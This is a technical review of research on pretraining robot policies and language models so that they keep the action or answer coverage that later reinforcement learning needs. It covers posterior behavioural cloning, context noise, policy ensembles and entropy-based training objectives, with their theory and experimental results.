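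Generating images and actions together takes a lot of compute for a large model, so the researchers used a simpler method on RoboCasa. They returned to the checkpoint chosen by their selection rule, measured how much the policy's actions varied for each training observation, and continued pretraining with random noise matching that variation in size and shape added to the demonstrated actions. This preserved pass@k at large $k$ while pass@1 improved. After SFT, however, the policy did only about as well as the selected checkpoint.

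## Can a policy be pretrained to keep the actions that RL will need?

Stopping training early can preserve a demonstrator's less common actions, but only if they appeared in the demonstrations. Wagenmaker and colleagues propose posterior behavioural cloning (PostBC) to keep actions that the demonstrator might take but happened not to show. PostBC makes the policy vary its actions more where the demonstrations leave the right behaviour uncertain. In their experiments, PostBC policies start out about as successful as ordinary cloned policies and usually improve more with RL.

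### Demonstrator action coverage

Let $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the demonstrator takes action $a$ in situation $s$. A policy $\pi$ has demonstrator action coverage $\gamma > 0$ if, for every situation and action,

$$\pi(a \mid s) \geq \gamma \, \pi_\beta(a \mid s).$$

If $\gamma = 0.1$, the policy takes each of the demonstrator's actions at least a tenth as often as the demonstrator does, so seeing a particular action takes at most ten times as many samples on average. A policy that never takes an action the demonstrator sometimes takes, however rarely, has no coverage in this sense. The definition is therefore stricter than the coverage profile, which barely changes when a rare response goes missing.

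### How cloning can leave RL with nothing to learn from

The theory assumes a limited number of situations and actions, so a policy can simply count. If situation $s$ appears $T(s)$ times in the demonstrations and the demonstrator takes action $a$ in $T(s,a)$ of them, the cloned policy is

$$\pi_{\text{bc}}(a \mid s) = \frac{T(s,a)}{T(s)},$$

and it chooses uniformly at random in situations it has never seen. Judged by its immediate performance, this policy is hard to beat. With $T$ demonstrations of a task that has $H$ steps and $S$ situations, its expected reward is at most about $H^2 S \log T / T$ below the demonstrator's. No method that uses only the demonstrations can guarantee a much smaller gap.

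A cloned policy can earn almost as much reward as its demonstrator and still be a hopeless starting point for RL. Suppose a single decision has three actions, and the demonstrator takes A 96% of the time, B 2% and C 2%. Only one of B and C earns a reward of 1, and the other two actions earn nothing. There is a 66% chance that ten demonstrations all show A, in which case the cloned policy always takes A. Its average reward is 0, only 0.02 below the demonstrator's, but it never tries the rewarded action, so RL has no reward to learn from.

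RL could in principle reach a reward of 1, but this policy only tries A, so even a million attempts wouldn't show whether B or C is the rewarded action. Sampling from the demonstrator would find the rewarded action after about 50 attempts on average. Wagenmaker and colleagues use a version of this example to prove that cloning can make later improvement impossible for any RL method that learns only from the cloned policy's attempts.

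In practice, a neural network would give B and C tiny probabilities instead of zero, but that is hardly better unless the RL method adds its own exploration.

### Why adding random actions everywhere costs too much

An obvious remedy is to make the policy act at random with some small probability $\alpha$:

$$\pi_{\text{u}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{bc}}(a \mid s) + \frac{\alpha}{A},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. Every action is now possible, but the policy also acts at random in situations where the demonstrations make the right action obvious.

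Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each with two possible actions, and a single wrong action ruins the attempt. If the policy acts at random 1% of the time, it makes a mistake on 0.5% of steps and completes the task only 61% of the time. Reducing the randomness to 0.1% raises the success rate to 95%. But suppose another situation appears only once in the demonstrations, and the demonstrator would take each action there half the time. The policy then gives the action missing from the demonstrations a probability of 0.0005, one thousandth of the demonstrator's 0.5.

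Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable on some tasks. To keep the expected reward within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\alpha$ can be at most $32\varepsilon$, and the coverage one can reliably guarantee is at most $64\varepsilon/A$. Matching cloning's own guarantee requires $\varepsilon$ to shrink roughly in proportion to $1/T$, so the guaranteed coverage gets worse as the number of demonstrations grows.

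### The posterior policy

PostBC adds more randomness where there is less evidence. It starts by assuming that every possible demonstrator is equally likely, then uses the demonstrations to update how plausible each one is. The posterior policy is the average of these demonstrators, weighted by their plausibility.

For a single situation, a demonstrator is a list of probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_A$ that add up to 1. Write $n_i$ for the number of times action $i$ appears and $n$ for the total. A demonstrator with these probabilities would produce the observed actions with probability $\prod_i p_i^{n_i}$, so this is its weight. Integrating over all possible lists gives

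$$\int \prod_i p_i^{n_i}\, dp = \frac{\prod_i n_i!}{(n+A-1)!} .$$

The weighted average of $p_a$ is the same integral with one extra occurrence of $a$, divided by the original integral:

$$\frac{(n_a+1)!}{(n+A)!}\cdot\frac{(n+A-1)!}{n_a!} = \frac{n_a+1}{n+A}.$$

In the earlier notation, the posterior policy is therefore

$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{T(s,a)+1}{T(s)+A} .$$

This is the policy that cloning would produce if every action had been observed one extra time in each state. Equivalently, it follows the cloned policy with probability $T(s)/(T(s)+A)$ and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random, so it becomes less random as observations of $s$ accumulate.

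Suppose there are four actions and the demonstrator has taken the same one every time.

| | Seen 5 times out of 5 | Seen 500 times out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, observed action | 1 | 1 |
| Cloned policy, each other action | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior policy, observed action | 6/9 = 0.667 | 501/504 = 0.994 |
| Posterior policy, each other action | 1/9 = 0.111 | 1/504 = 0.002 |

The cloned policy is equally certain in both cases, although five observations are weak evidence that the demonstrator never does anything else.

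The posterior policy also resolves the conflict in the 100-step task. It gives the unseen action a probability of 1/3 in the situation that appears once. If each of the 100 familiar situations appears 10,000 times, the policy takes a wrong action about once in 10,000 steps and completes the task 99% of the time.

### Which loss the example counts against

In the example with five observations, the cloned policy has a training loss of 0 and the posterior policy has a loss of 0.41. Despite its lower loss, the cloned policy is the worse starting point for RL if another action turns out to be needed.

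Held-out loss gives the opposite ranking if the demonstrator sometimes takes another action. Suppose the demonstrator takes the observed action 91% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. Five observations would then all show that action 62% of the time, so the data in the example would not be surprising. The cloned policy's expected held-out cross-entropy is infinite, because it gives zero probability to actions the demonstrator sometimes takes, while the posterior policy's is 0.57.

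More generally, averaging the held-out loss of a policy $q$ over all the plausible demonstrators gives

$$-\sum_a \pi_{\text{post}}(a \mid s)\,\log q(a \mid s),$$

which is lowest when $q = \pi_{\text{post}}$. Under the assumptions of the theory, then, the posterior policy is exactly the one that someone trying to minimise expected held-out cross-entropy should choose. The argument for PostBC is an argument against fitting a small dataset too closely, not against low held-out loss.

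### What the theorems guarantee

Because randomness is costly in long tasks, Wagenmaker and colleagues mix the two policies:

$$\hat\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{bc}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{post}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\max\{A,\, H,\, \log(HT)\}} .$$

(Their version smooths $\pi_{\text{post}}$ slightly more when $HT$ is much larger than $A$.) The example with five observations has one decision and four actions, so $\alpha = 1/4$ and each unseen action has a probability of 2.8%.

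Their Theorem 1 says that this mixture has the same performance guarantee as cloning, up to a constant factor:

$$J(\pi_\beta) - \mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)] \lesssim \frac{H^2 S \log T}{T},$$

where $J$ is expected reward. It also says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every action in every situation satisfies

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \gtrsim \frac{1}{A+H+\log(HT)}\,\min\left\{\frac{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}{\log(SH/\delta)},\; \frac{1}{A+\log(HT)}\right\}.$$

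Up to logarithms and constants, the policy takes the demonstrator's rarer actions about $1/(A+H)$ times as often as the demonstrator does. With four actions ($A=4$) and 20 steps ($H=20$), finding one of these actions takes about 24 times as many samples from the policy as from the demonstrator. The guarantee is weaker for actions that the demonstrator takes often, where the factor can be as high as $A(A+H)$, or 96 in this example. Unlike the corresponding factor for uniform noise, neither factor grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

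The extra randomness lowers performance little because it occurs mostly in situations that rarely come up. If a situation occurs in a share $w$ of attempts, it appears about $wT$ times in $T$ demonstrations, and the posterior policy acts at random there with probability about $A/(wT+A)$, where $A$ is the number of actions. The chance of reaching the situation and then acting at random is $wA/(wT+A)$, which is always below $A/T$. With four actions and 1,000 demonstrations, that is less than 0.4% for any situation.

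Theorem 2 shows that no method can do much better. It considers a family of one-step problems with $A$ actions and any method whose expected reward is within $c \log T/T$ of the demonstrator's on all of them. If such a method reliably achieves coverage $\gamma$, then

$$\gamma \leq c\,\frac{\log T}{A} .$$

In these problems, only one action earns a reward. The demonstrator nearly always takes it, but may also take one other action with probability $1/(2T)$. About 61% of the time, $T$ demonstrations don't include this rare action, so the data don't identify it. The method then has to divide a small amount of probability among all the candidates, because giving them more would reduce the reward too much. PostBC's coverage of about $1/(A+H)$ is therefore close to the best possible when the task has no more steps than actions. For longer tasks, a better method might exist.

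### From counting to continuous actions

A robot almost never sees exactly the same situation twice, so it can't count actions. To adapt the idea, Wagenmaker and colleagues start with a simpler case, in which the demonstrator's actions in one situation vary around an unknown average with a known variance $\sigma^2$. If their prior belief about the average has variance 1, then after $T$ observations the remaining uncertainty has variance

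$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+T}.$$

Sampling from the posterior policy means taking an action from the cloned policy and adding noise with this variance. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the actions have a standard deviation of 0.28 after one observation and 0.201 after 100. The researchers also prove that one can sample from the remaining uncertainty by adding suitable noise to the data and fitting the average again. Repeating this many times shows how uncertain the average is, which suggests doing the same with neural networks:

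1. Make several versions of the demonstration dataset by drawing from it at random with replacement. Some examples appear more than once in a version, and others not at all. This is called bootstrapping.
2. Train a simple network on each version to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation, using squared error.
3. In each situation, compute the covariance of the networks' predictions, $\Sigma(s)$. It measures how much they disagree and in which directions.
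4. Train a diffusion policy on the original demonstrations, but replace each recorded action $a$ with $a + \alpha w$, where $w$ is fresh random noise with covariance $\Sigma(s)$. Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the noise.

Suppose five networks predict wrist angles of 29°, 30°, 30°, 30° and 31° in one situation, and 10°, 20°, 35°, 35° and 50° in another. At $\alpha = 1$, the training noise has a standard deviation of about 0.6° in the first situation and 14° in the second. After training, the policy produces the wider spread in the second situation without needing the five networks.

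The practical method can give unseen actions much less probability than the counting formula does. If all five demonstrations of a situation show the same action, every bootstrapped dataset that includes any of them shows that action too. The networks may then predict the same action, and PostBC may add almost no noise, whereas the formula gives the unseen actions a total probability of one third. Adding noise to the actions instead of bootstrapping would be closer to the theory, but the researchers found that bootstrapping usually worked better.

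### Results in simulation

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested PostBC on two simulated benchmarks, using three Robomimic tasks (lifting a block, moving a can and fitting a nut over a square peg) and 16 Libero kitchen tasks. They trained a separate policy for each Robomimic task. For Libero, a single policy learned all 16 tasks from images and written instructions, with 25 demonstrations per task. They compared PostBC with ordinary cloning and with a version that adds the same amount of noise to the recorded actions in every situation.

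One set of experiments used Best-of-N, with a critic choosing among the policy's sampled actions at each step. To train the critic, the researchers ran each pretrained policy 1,000 or 2,000 times on a task. The table shows success rates after 2,000 runs.

| Tasks | Cloning | Uniform noise | PostBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic Lift | 68.1% | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| Robomimic Can | 76.9% | 82.4% | 84.5% |
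| Robomimic Square | 54.4% | 54.2% | 56.8% |
| Libero scene 1 (5 tasks) | 46.1% | 63.1% | 77.7% |
| Libero scene 2 (7 tasks) | 23.9% | 29.0% | 49.5% |
| Libero scene 3 (4 tasks) | 45.8% | 60.8% | 70.0% |
| All 16 Libero tasks | 36.3% | 47.6% | 63.4% |

On Libero, PostBC scores 27 percentage points higher than cloning. Uniform noise achieves about 40% of that gain, so making the actions more varied helps even when the noise doesn't depend on the evidence. On Square, PostBC and cloning differ by less than the standard error of PostBC's score. The Libero averages differ by more than their standard errors, but they come from only two or three pretraining runs per method.

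The wider choice of actions did not make the policies worse before RL. Across the Libero tasks, the average success rate was 23.5% for PostBC, 22.2% for cloning and 20.9% for uniform noise. On each Robomimic task, the success rates of PostBC and cloning were within two percentage points of each other.

The researchers also tested two RL methods made for diffusion policies. DSRL leaves the pretrained policy unchanged and learns which random noise to start from when generating an action. DPPO updates the policy's weights with policy gradients. With DSRL, PostBC did much better than the other two kinds of pretraining on Square, and it needed about half as many samples as cloning to reach a 75% success rate on Lift and Can. It also made good progress on the scene 2 Libero tasks, where DSRL failed after the other two. With DPPO, PostBC needed about half as many samples as cloning to reach 75%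 on Square.

A wider starting distribution helped even with DPPO, which can change the policy itself, whereas DSRL and Best-of-N can only choose among actions that the pretrained policy generates.

PostBC's advantage depends on having few demonstrations. The Robomimic policies in the DSRL and DPPO experiments learned from 5, 10 or 30 demonstrations, partly to leave room for RL to improve them. With 50 demonstrations of Square, ordinary cloning and uniform noise did as well as PostBC after DSRL. The theory predicts this, because PostBC adds little noise when the networks have enough data to make similar predictions.

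PostBC also requires some tuning. The researchers say $\alpha = 1$ typically works well, but the settings they report range from 0.25 to 4, and the Libero Best-of-N result used 4. On Lift, setting $\alpha$ too high reduced success before and after RL. They also tuned the uniform noise, so the tuning doesn't obviously favour PostBC.

### Results on a real robot

The real-robot experiment used a WidowX arm and ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. The researchers trained one policy with cloning and one with PostBC, then ran each 100 times on that task and 100 times on picking up a banana, which was not in the demonstrations. They used these attempts to train a critic, as in the simulated Best-of-N experiments. The table shows successes in 20 test trials.

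| Task | Cloning, before | PostBC, before | Cloning, Best-of-N | PostBC, Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up banana | 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Put corn in pot | 3 | 7 | 5 | 13 |

PostBC finished ahead on both tasks. On the corn task, it gained six successes, while cloning gained two. But with 20 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the sizes of these differences are very uncertain. The researchers also tried several numbers of candidate actions and several lengths of critic training, and reported the best result for each method.

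### Does PostBC explore better or choose better?

A wider range of actions could let the policy collect more informative experience for the critic, or it could give the critic better actions to choose from. Best-of-N can separate these two effects because one policy can collect the data while another generates the candidate actions. Wagenmaker and colleagues tried all four combinations on Lift with 2,000 runs.

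| Policy that collected the data | Choosing among the cloned policy's actions | Choosing among PostBC's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 68.1% | 82.7% |
| PostBC | 29.4% | 81.3% |

When PostBC generated the candidates, the choice of policy used to collect the data made almost no difference. The gain came from having better actions available at test time. In the example with actions A, B and C, by contrast, the cloned policy fails because it never collects the information that RL needs. The paper doesn't explain why success fell to 29.4% when the critic was trained on PostBC's attempts but chose among the cloned policy's actions. Perhaps the critic was unreliable on actions from a policy whose attempts it wasn't trained on.

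This experiment covers one task. The researchers couldn't separate the two effects in DSRL or DPPO, where the same policy collects data and generates actions throughout.

More variety helps only if enough of it is useful, since Sun and Song found that scattered bad actions can make RL harder. On a Libero task of putting a bowl in a drawer, the PostBC policy varied its movements mostly around the bowl, the hardest part to get right. The policy trained with uniform noise also moved to an unrelated plate.

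In the MimicGen tests described earlier, PostBC lowered pass@1 on some tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest that a randomly shifted action may no longer fit the observation paired with it. Their generative data augmentation had a higher pass@10 than PostBC.

None of these experiments directly tests the claim that lower cross-entropy loss goes with worse RL results. Wagenmaker and colleagues compare pretraining methods but don't report how the policies' losses relate to their success after RL. PostBC probably has a higher training loss on the original recorded actions, because it learns from altered ones, but that alone doesn't show that a higher loss helps. The experiments are all in robotics, and the researchers leave language models to future work.

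### Adding noise to what the policy sees

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TMRL* that adding noise to actions is a poor way to explore. PostBC's noise is usually independent from one moment to the next, so a robot may jitter around its usual movement instead of trying a different one. They call this "dithering". They instead add noise to the policy's inputs, which they call its context and which can include camera images, a goal position or an instruction.

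During pretraining, the policy receives a noisy version of the context $c$,

$$\tilde c = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,c + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I),$$

and has to generate the original, unaltered action. The noise level $t$ varies at random from example to example, and the policy is told what it is. As $t$ increases, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0. With no noise, the policy imitates what the demonstrator did in that context. With maximum noise, the context is unrecognisable, and the policy can only produce the whole range of actions in its training data. In between, it confuses similar contexts and so borrows actions from one when faced with another. These are complete sequences that resemble real demonstrations, not random disturbances.

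RL then trains a small additional policy that chooses, at each decision, how much noise to use and, as in DSRL, the random starting point for generating an action. This policy can explore widely when the pretrained behaviour isn't working and turn the noise down when precision matters. In one real-robot task, the pretrained policy nearly always reached for a carrot when it should have picked up a sausage. After RL, the robot used a lot of context noise while choosing what to reach for and less once it had picked up the sausage.

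A theorem describes how noise makes the policy behave more similarly in different contexts. If $p_\sigma(\cdot \mid c)$ is the distribution of actions after adding Gaussian noise $\sigma w$ to context $c$, then

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p_\sigma(\cdot \mid c),\, p_\sigma(\cdot \mid c')\big) \leq \frac{\mathbb{E}\|w\|}{\sigma}\,\|c-c'\| .$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In one dimension, $\mathbb{E}\|w\|$ is about 0.8, so for contexts 1 unit apart, noise with $\sigma = 2$ guarantees a TV of at most 0.4. In 1,000 dimensions, $\mathbb{E}\|w\|$ is about 32, and the bound is uninformative unless $\sigma$ is more than 32 times the distance between the contexts. Comparing the two noise distributions directly gives a tighter bound, $\|c-c'\|/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Neither bound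 guarantees that the borrowed actions will be useful, which depends on whether nearby contexts call for similar behaviour.

Hong and colleagues compared the method with PostBC on two simulated tasks from the OGBench benchmark. In one, the policy had to navigate a larger maze than any it had seen in training, and in the other, a robot arm had to move a cube from starting positions it had not seen. Before RL, the policy with context noise had higher pass@k than PostBC and ordinary cloning at every $k$ tested. On the cube task, the other two never succeeded at any $k$.

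After RL, the new method succeeded nearly 100% of the time on both the maze and cube tasks. DSRL starting from an ordinary cloned policy succeeded about 90% of the time in the maze and almost never on the cube task. Starting DSRL from PostBC instead made little difference.

These results don't contradict PostBC's earlier success, because the experiments by Wagenmaker and colleagues mostly used tasks for which the policy had some demonstrations. PostBC adds noise in the situations that appear in its demonstrations. In an unfamiliar situation, nothing in its training directly ensures that the policy will vary its actions, even though the counting formula would make them uniformly random.

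The comparison after RL also favors the new method in one way, because only that method can change its noise level during RL. The pass@k results are a fairer test of pretraining because they used a fixed noise level. In a separate experiment, Hong and colleagues replaced context noise with classifier-free guidance, another way to move between narrow and broad action distributions. Guidance did much worse, which suggests that an adjustable range of actions isn't enough alone.

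On three real-robot tasks, the method reached near-perfect success within an hour of robot time per experiment, while DSRL performed poorly. The researchers left PostBC out of these tests because it had performed much like DSRL in simulation and would have required extra training. The evidence that context noise is better than PostBC therefore comes from only two simulated tasks. The researchers warn that borrowing actions from other contexts can be unsafe and that the method still needs too many attempts for many practical tasks.

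### Collecting experience with several policies

PostBC uses disagreement between networks to widen the range of actions a single policy takes. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) instead runs several policies and pools their experience to help the critic.

They first tried training the critic on the demonstrations before RL. On six simulated tasks from Robomimic and OGBench, this had little or no lasting benefit over starting with a random critic, and on several tasks it made RL worse. They argue that this is because such a critic learns the value of actions under the pretrained policy, whereas RL needs their value under the improved policy it is meant to produce. Three ways of pushing the critic towards higher-value actions without new experience also failed to help.

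A single policy's experience gives the critic little variety in actions to learn from. The researchers found that one policy's actions in a given situation clustered tightly, while actions from three policies trained on the same data were much more spread out. A critic trained on one policy's attempts gave nearly the same value to every action in a situation, so RL couldn't use those values to choose between actions.

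Their method, Initialization via Policy Ensemble (IPE), therefore trains several extra policies on the same demonstrations or on different subsets of them. Each policy attempts the task, and all the attempts go into the data the critic learns from at the start of RL. On average, performance after RL was 1.26 times as high as with a critic pretrained on the demonstrations. Results generally improved with more policies and were best with five. The total number of attempts stayed the same, so the gain came from the variety of the data and not just the amount.

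More varied data didn't help the critic in the Lift experiment, but that critic learned from 2,000 attempts and then stayed fixed. IPE adds only 20 to 200 attempts before RL, and its critic keeps learning during RL. Variety may matter more when there is less data, or when the critic has to guide further exploration.

IPE doesn't change the pretrained policy, so it doesn't show that a different pretraining loss would help. Dong and colleagues tested it only with RL methods that reuse past experience and didn't compare it with PostBC. On a real robot, the extra attempts would also take time.

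## Can the language-model training objective be changed to help RL?

Changing the training objective can probably help RL, but the best evidence doesn't favour making the model less confident, which the overconfidence explanation seems to call for. In the one study that varied the pretraining loss and then ran RL directly, settings that made a model slightly more confident mostly gave better results than settings that made it less confident. The other proposals rest on theory, on tests that stopped before RL, or on tests that combined RL with SFT.

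### Cross-entropy as a one-step RL problem

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, treat next-token training as a form of RL in which every token is a complete episode. In a context $s$, the model samples a token $a$ and earns a reward only if it matches the token $x$ that comes next in the text. Suppose that the reward for a match is one divided by the token's probability. The expected policy gradient is then

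$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[a=x]}{\pi(a \mid s)}\,\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s) = \nabla \log \pi(x \mid s),$$

which is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.01, it would sample that token once in 100 tries and earn a reward of 100. Pretraining computes the average over all tokens exactly, without sampling, so it can teach a token that the model would almost never produce. RL has to wait for the token to turn up.

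Writing cross-entropy this way makes it easy to try other rewards. The first change by Wu and colleagues rescales the reward for the right token, whose probability is $p$:

$$r_{\text{right}} = \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{(1-p)^{\beta}} .$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives cross-entropy. Any other value multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by $w(p) = p^{\,1-(1-p)^\beta}$. The experiments used $\beta=-0.25$, which favours precision, and $\beta=0.5$, which favours entropy.

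| Probability of the right token | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with $\beta = -0.25$ | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Weight with $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The weights stay close to 1, but they change the probabilities the model converges to. Suppose one token follows a context 50% of the time, and fifty others each follow it 1% of the time. A model trained to convergence with cross-entropy gives the common token 50%. With the new weights, each token's probability becomes proportional to its frequency times its weight, so the common token gets about 53% in the precision setting and 45% in the entropy setting.

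The second change concerns wrong tokens. Cross-entropy gives them a reward of zero, and they lose probability only because the right token gains it. Wu and colleagues treat the model's 100 most likely tokens differently from the rest:

$$r_{\text{wrong}} = \begin{cases} \tilde\lambda & \text{if the token is among the top 100,} \\ \hat\lambda & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Setting $\hat\lambda=-0.1$ and $\tilde\lambda=0$ has the same effect as adding 0.1 times the total probability of the unlikely wrong tokens to the loss. Setting $\tilde\lambda=0.1$ and $\hat\lambda=0$ instead gives the model a small reward for keeping probability on likely alternatives.

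### Precision gave RL a better start than entropy

The researchers pretrained models of five sizes on 500 billion tokens. Two were ordinary ("dense") models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. The other three, with 5, 10 and 20 billion parameters in total, were mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. They gave three of the five another 100 billion tokens of mid-training and then 1,000 steps of GRPO on mathematics, with no separate SFT stage.

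Perplexity was similar under all the settings, but entropy differed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether low loss is harmful, but it is a good test of whether a model with a more spread-out output distribution is a better starting point for RL at roughly the same loss.

The table gives average scores in per cent. The pass@64 scores before RL come from four mathematics benchmarks and the scores after RL from six, so the two shouldn't be compared.

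| Pretraining setting | 4B, pass@1 after RL | 10B, pass@1 after RL | 20B, pass@1 after RL | 20B, pass@64 before RL | 20B, pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20.5 | 14.4 | 34.8 | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| Precision ($\beta=-0.25$) | 21.3 | 16.2 | 36.1 | 66.8 | 67.5 |
| Entropy ($\beta=0.5$) | 21.4 | 14.5 | 32.4 | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| Penalty on unlikely wrong tokens | 21.3 | 16.5 | 36.0 | 65.7 | 67.6 |
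| Reward for likely wrong tokens | 21.2 | 14.7 | 34.1 | 67.1 | 64.6 |

On pass@1, the precision setting beat the entropy setting by 1.7 points for the 10-billion-parameter model and 3.7 points for the 20-billion one. Wu and colleagues call the advantage consistent for the two smaller models, which is too strong, because the two settings finished level for the 4-billion-parameter model, though the precision setting led at every earlier evaluation. On pass@64, neither setting was consistently ahead in the smaller models. The entropy setting finished half a point ahead in the largest, but pass@64 often moved by one or two points between evaluations of the same run.

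These results are evidence against a simple version of the overconfidence explanation, in which any extra confidence before RL is harmful. The precision setting makes a model somewhat more confident than its data justify, but RL worked at least as well starting from a model trained with it as from one trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

These results are consistent with the coverage explanation. Before RL, the 20-billion-parameter model trained for precision had a higher pass@64 than the one trained with cross-entropy, in both mathematics and programming (84.6% against 82.7%). It found right answers to more problems despite having lower entropy.

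This is possible because probability on nonsense raises entropy, as does probability on good alternatives. Suppose a model gives 1% of its probability at every token of a 500-token solution to tokens that would ruin it. Only 0.7% of its samples avoid all of those tokens, but 37% do if the model cuts that share to 0.2%. Removing implausible tokens can therefore make every good solution easier to find, including the rare ones. This is also consistent with the failure of the label-smoothing experiment, which spread probability over the whole vocabulary.

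Extra entropy at the start of RL may not last, either. Models pretrained with $\beta=0.5$ quickly lost entropy early in RL, and their responses became much shorter. The researchers interpreted the shorter responses as a sign that the models were reasoning less.

The benefit of precision may depend on model size. After pretraining, the one-billion-parameter model averaged 31.4% over 19 benchmarks with the precision setting and 31.6% with cross-entropy. After mid-training, the 20-billion-parameter model averaged 60.4% with the precision setting and 59.5% with cross-entropy.

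The precision setting changes the weight on a token by at most about 14%, so the experiment can't show what happens with severe overconfidence, such as that of a model after dozens of passes over a small SFT dataset. Each setting also has only one reported RL run per model size, and all the RL was on mathematics. Pass@64 before RL didn't reliably predict the results. In the largest model, the setting that rewarded likely alternatives had the highest pass@64 but finished below ordinary cross-entropy.

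### Penalising entropy when any correct answer counts

Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, go further and penalise entropy directly, during SFT. For a recorded solution of $T$ tokens, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[-\log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \lambda\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. RL methods more often add an entropy bonus, which has the opposite sign.

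They argue that log loss is a poor substitute for accuracy when a problem has several correct solutions and the data show only one. A verifier accepts any correct solution, so the model's error rate is the total probability it gives to incorrect ones. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the solution in the data. Suppose two models each give that solution a probability of 0.5. The first gives the remaining 0.5 to another correct solution, and the second gives it to an incorrect one. They have the same loss, but the first is always right and the second is right half the time.

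The paper also gives an example in which cross-entropy picks the worse model. Every question has three possible answers, of which 1 and 2 are correct. The demonstrator gives each correct answer half the time, and one candidate model does the same. Each of the other candidates assigns probability 5/8 to one correct answer, 1/8 to the other and 1/4 to the wrong answer. There is one such model for every possible choice of which correct answer to favour on each question. If each training question appears only once, one of these models favours the recorded answer every time. Its training loss is 0.47, compared with 0.69 for the model that matches the demonstrator. Cross-entropy therefore selects a model that is wrong a quarter of the time, however many questions the dataset contains.

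Held-out loss would reveal the problem, as in several earlier examples. On new questions, the selected model assigns the higher probability to the recorded answer only half the time, so its expected loss is 1.27, well above 0.69.

The selected model also has no serious coverage problem. It never underweights a correct answer by more than a factor of 4, and with four samples it finds a correct answer 99.6% of the time. Cross-entropy fails at pass@1 in this example, whereas in the graph-search experiments in *The Coverage Principle* it failed at larger $k$.

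An entropy penalty helps here because the model that matches the demonstrator has lower entropy (0.69) than the others (0.90), so it has the lower total loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.08.

The general theorem replaces the entropy with a smoothed count of the answers that have non-zero probability:

$$S_\alpha(p) = \Big(\sum_y p(y)^\alpha\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} .$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the exact count, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1, it becomes the exponential of the entropy. Dhanakshirur and colleagues prove that minimising $-\log p(y) + \lambda S_\alpha(p)$ brings the error rate as close to zero as desired, given enough data, under these conditions:

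- The demonstrator gives only correct answers, and the model class contains the demonstrator.
- The models in the class differ in only finitely many ways in which answers they give non-zero probability.
- No non-zero probability is below some fixed minimum.
- As the dataset grows, $\lambda$ increases without limit and $\alpha$ falls towards 0.

Cross-entropy has no such guarantee, as the example with three answers shows. But the theorem applies only loosely to language models. A softmax gives every answer some probability, so counting possible answers doesn't distinguish between models, and the smallest probabilities are so small that the theorem would require an impossible amount of data. In the experiments, values of $\alpha$ near 0 did badly, and the researchers used ordinary entropy with a fixed $\lambda$.

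Qwen2.5-Instruct models were finetuned for three epochs on 300 to 1,000 problems. The table compares training with cross-entropy to training with the best penalty strength, first when the model always chooses its most likely token (greedy) and then when it samples at a temperature of 0.8.

| Benchmark and model | Cross-entropy, greedy | With penalty, greedy | Cross-entropy, sampled | With penalty, sampled |
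|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics), 1.5B | 49.1% | 58.2% | 38.3% | 57.3% |
| MBPP (programming), 1.5B | 52.7% | 57.1% | 42.2% | 52.4% |
| MATH (mathematics), 7B | 42.0% | 47.2% | 37.0% | 46.8% |

The best penalty strength was $\lambda = 8$, the highest value tested, on GSM8K, but only 1 on MBPP, where most of the benefit had gone by $\lambda = 3$. The researchers picked these values using the test problems, so the best results are slightly optimistic, though every penalty strength in the main experiments beat cross-entropy. The gains with sampling are harder to interpret than those with greedy decoding, because a model with lower entropy behaves as if it were sampled at a lower temperature, and temperature doesn't affect greedy decoding.

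Another test supports the explanation that the penalty helps by moving probability away from mistakes. The researchers trained the model to give only the final number on GSM8K, so each problem had a single acceptable response. The penalty then had no clear benefit, and at $\lambda=8$ it cut accuracy from 11.2% to 5.6%.

These experiments included no RL, measured only pass@1, and left Best-of-N as an open question. There is good reason to expect a conflict, because the penalty doesn't distinguish a second correct route from a mistake. Suppose that at some point in a problem, the solutions in the data take one valid route 70% of the time and another 30%. A model that fully minimised the penalised loss would give the second route about 10% at $\lambda=1$ and 0.8% at $\lambda=8$. If a new problem could be solved only by the second route, a group of 16 samples would include it 11% of the time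 at $\lambda=8$, compared with more than 99% for a model that matched the data.

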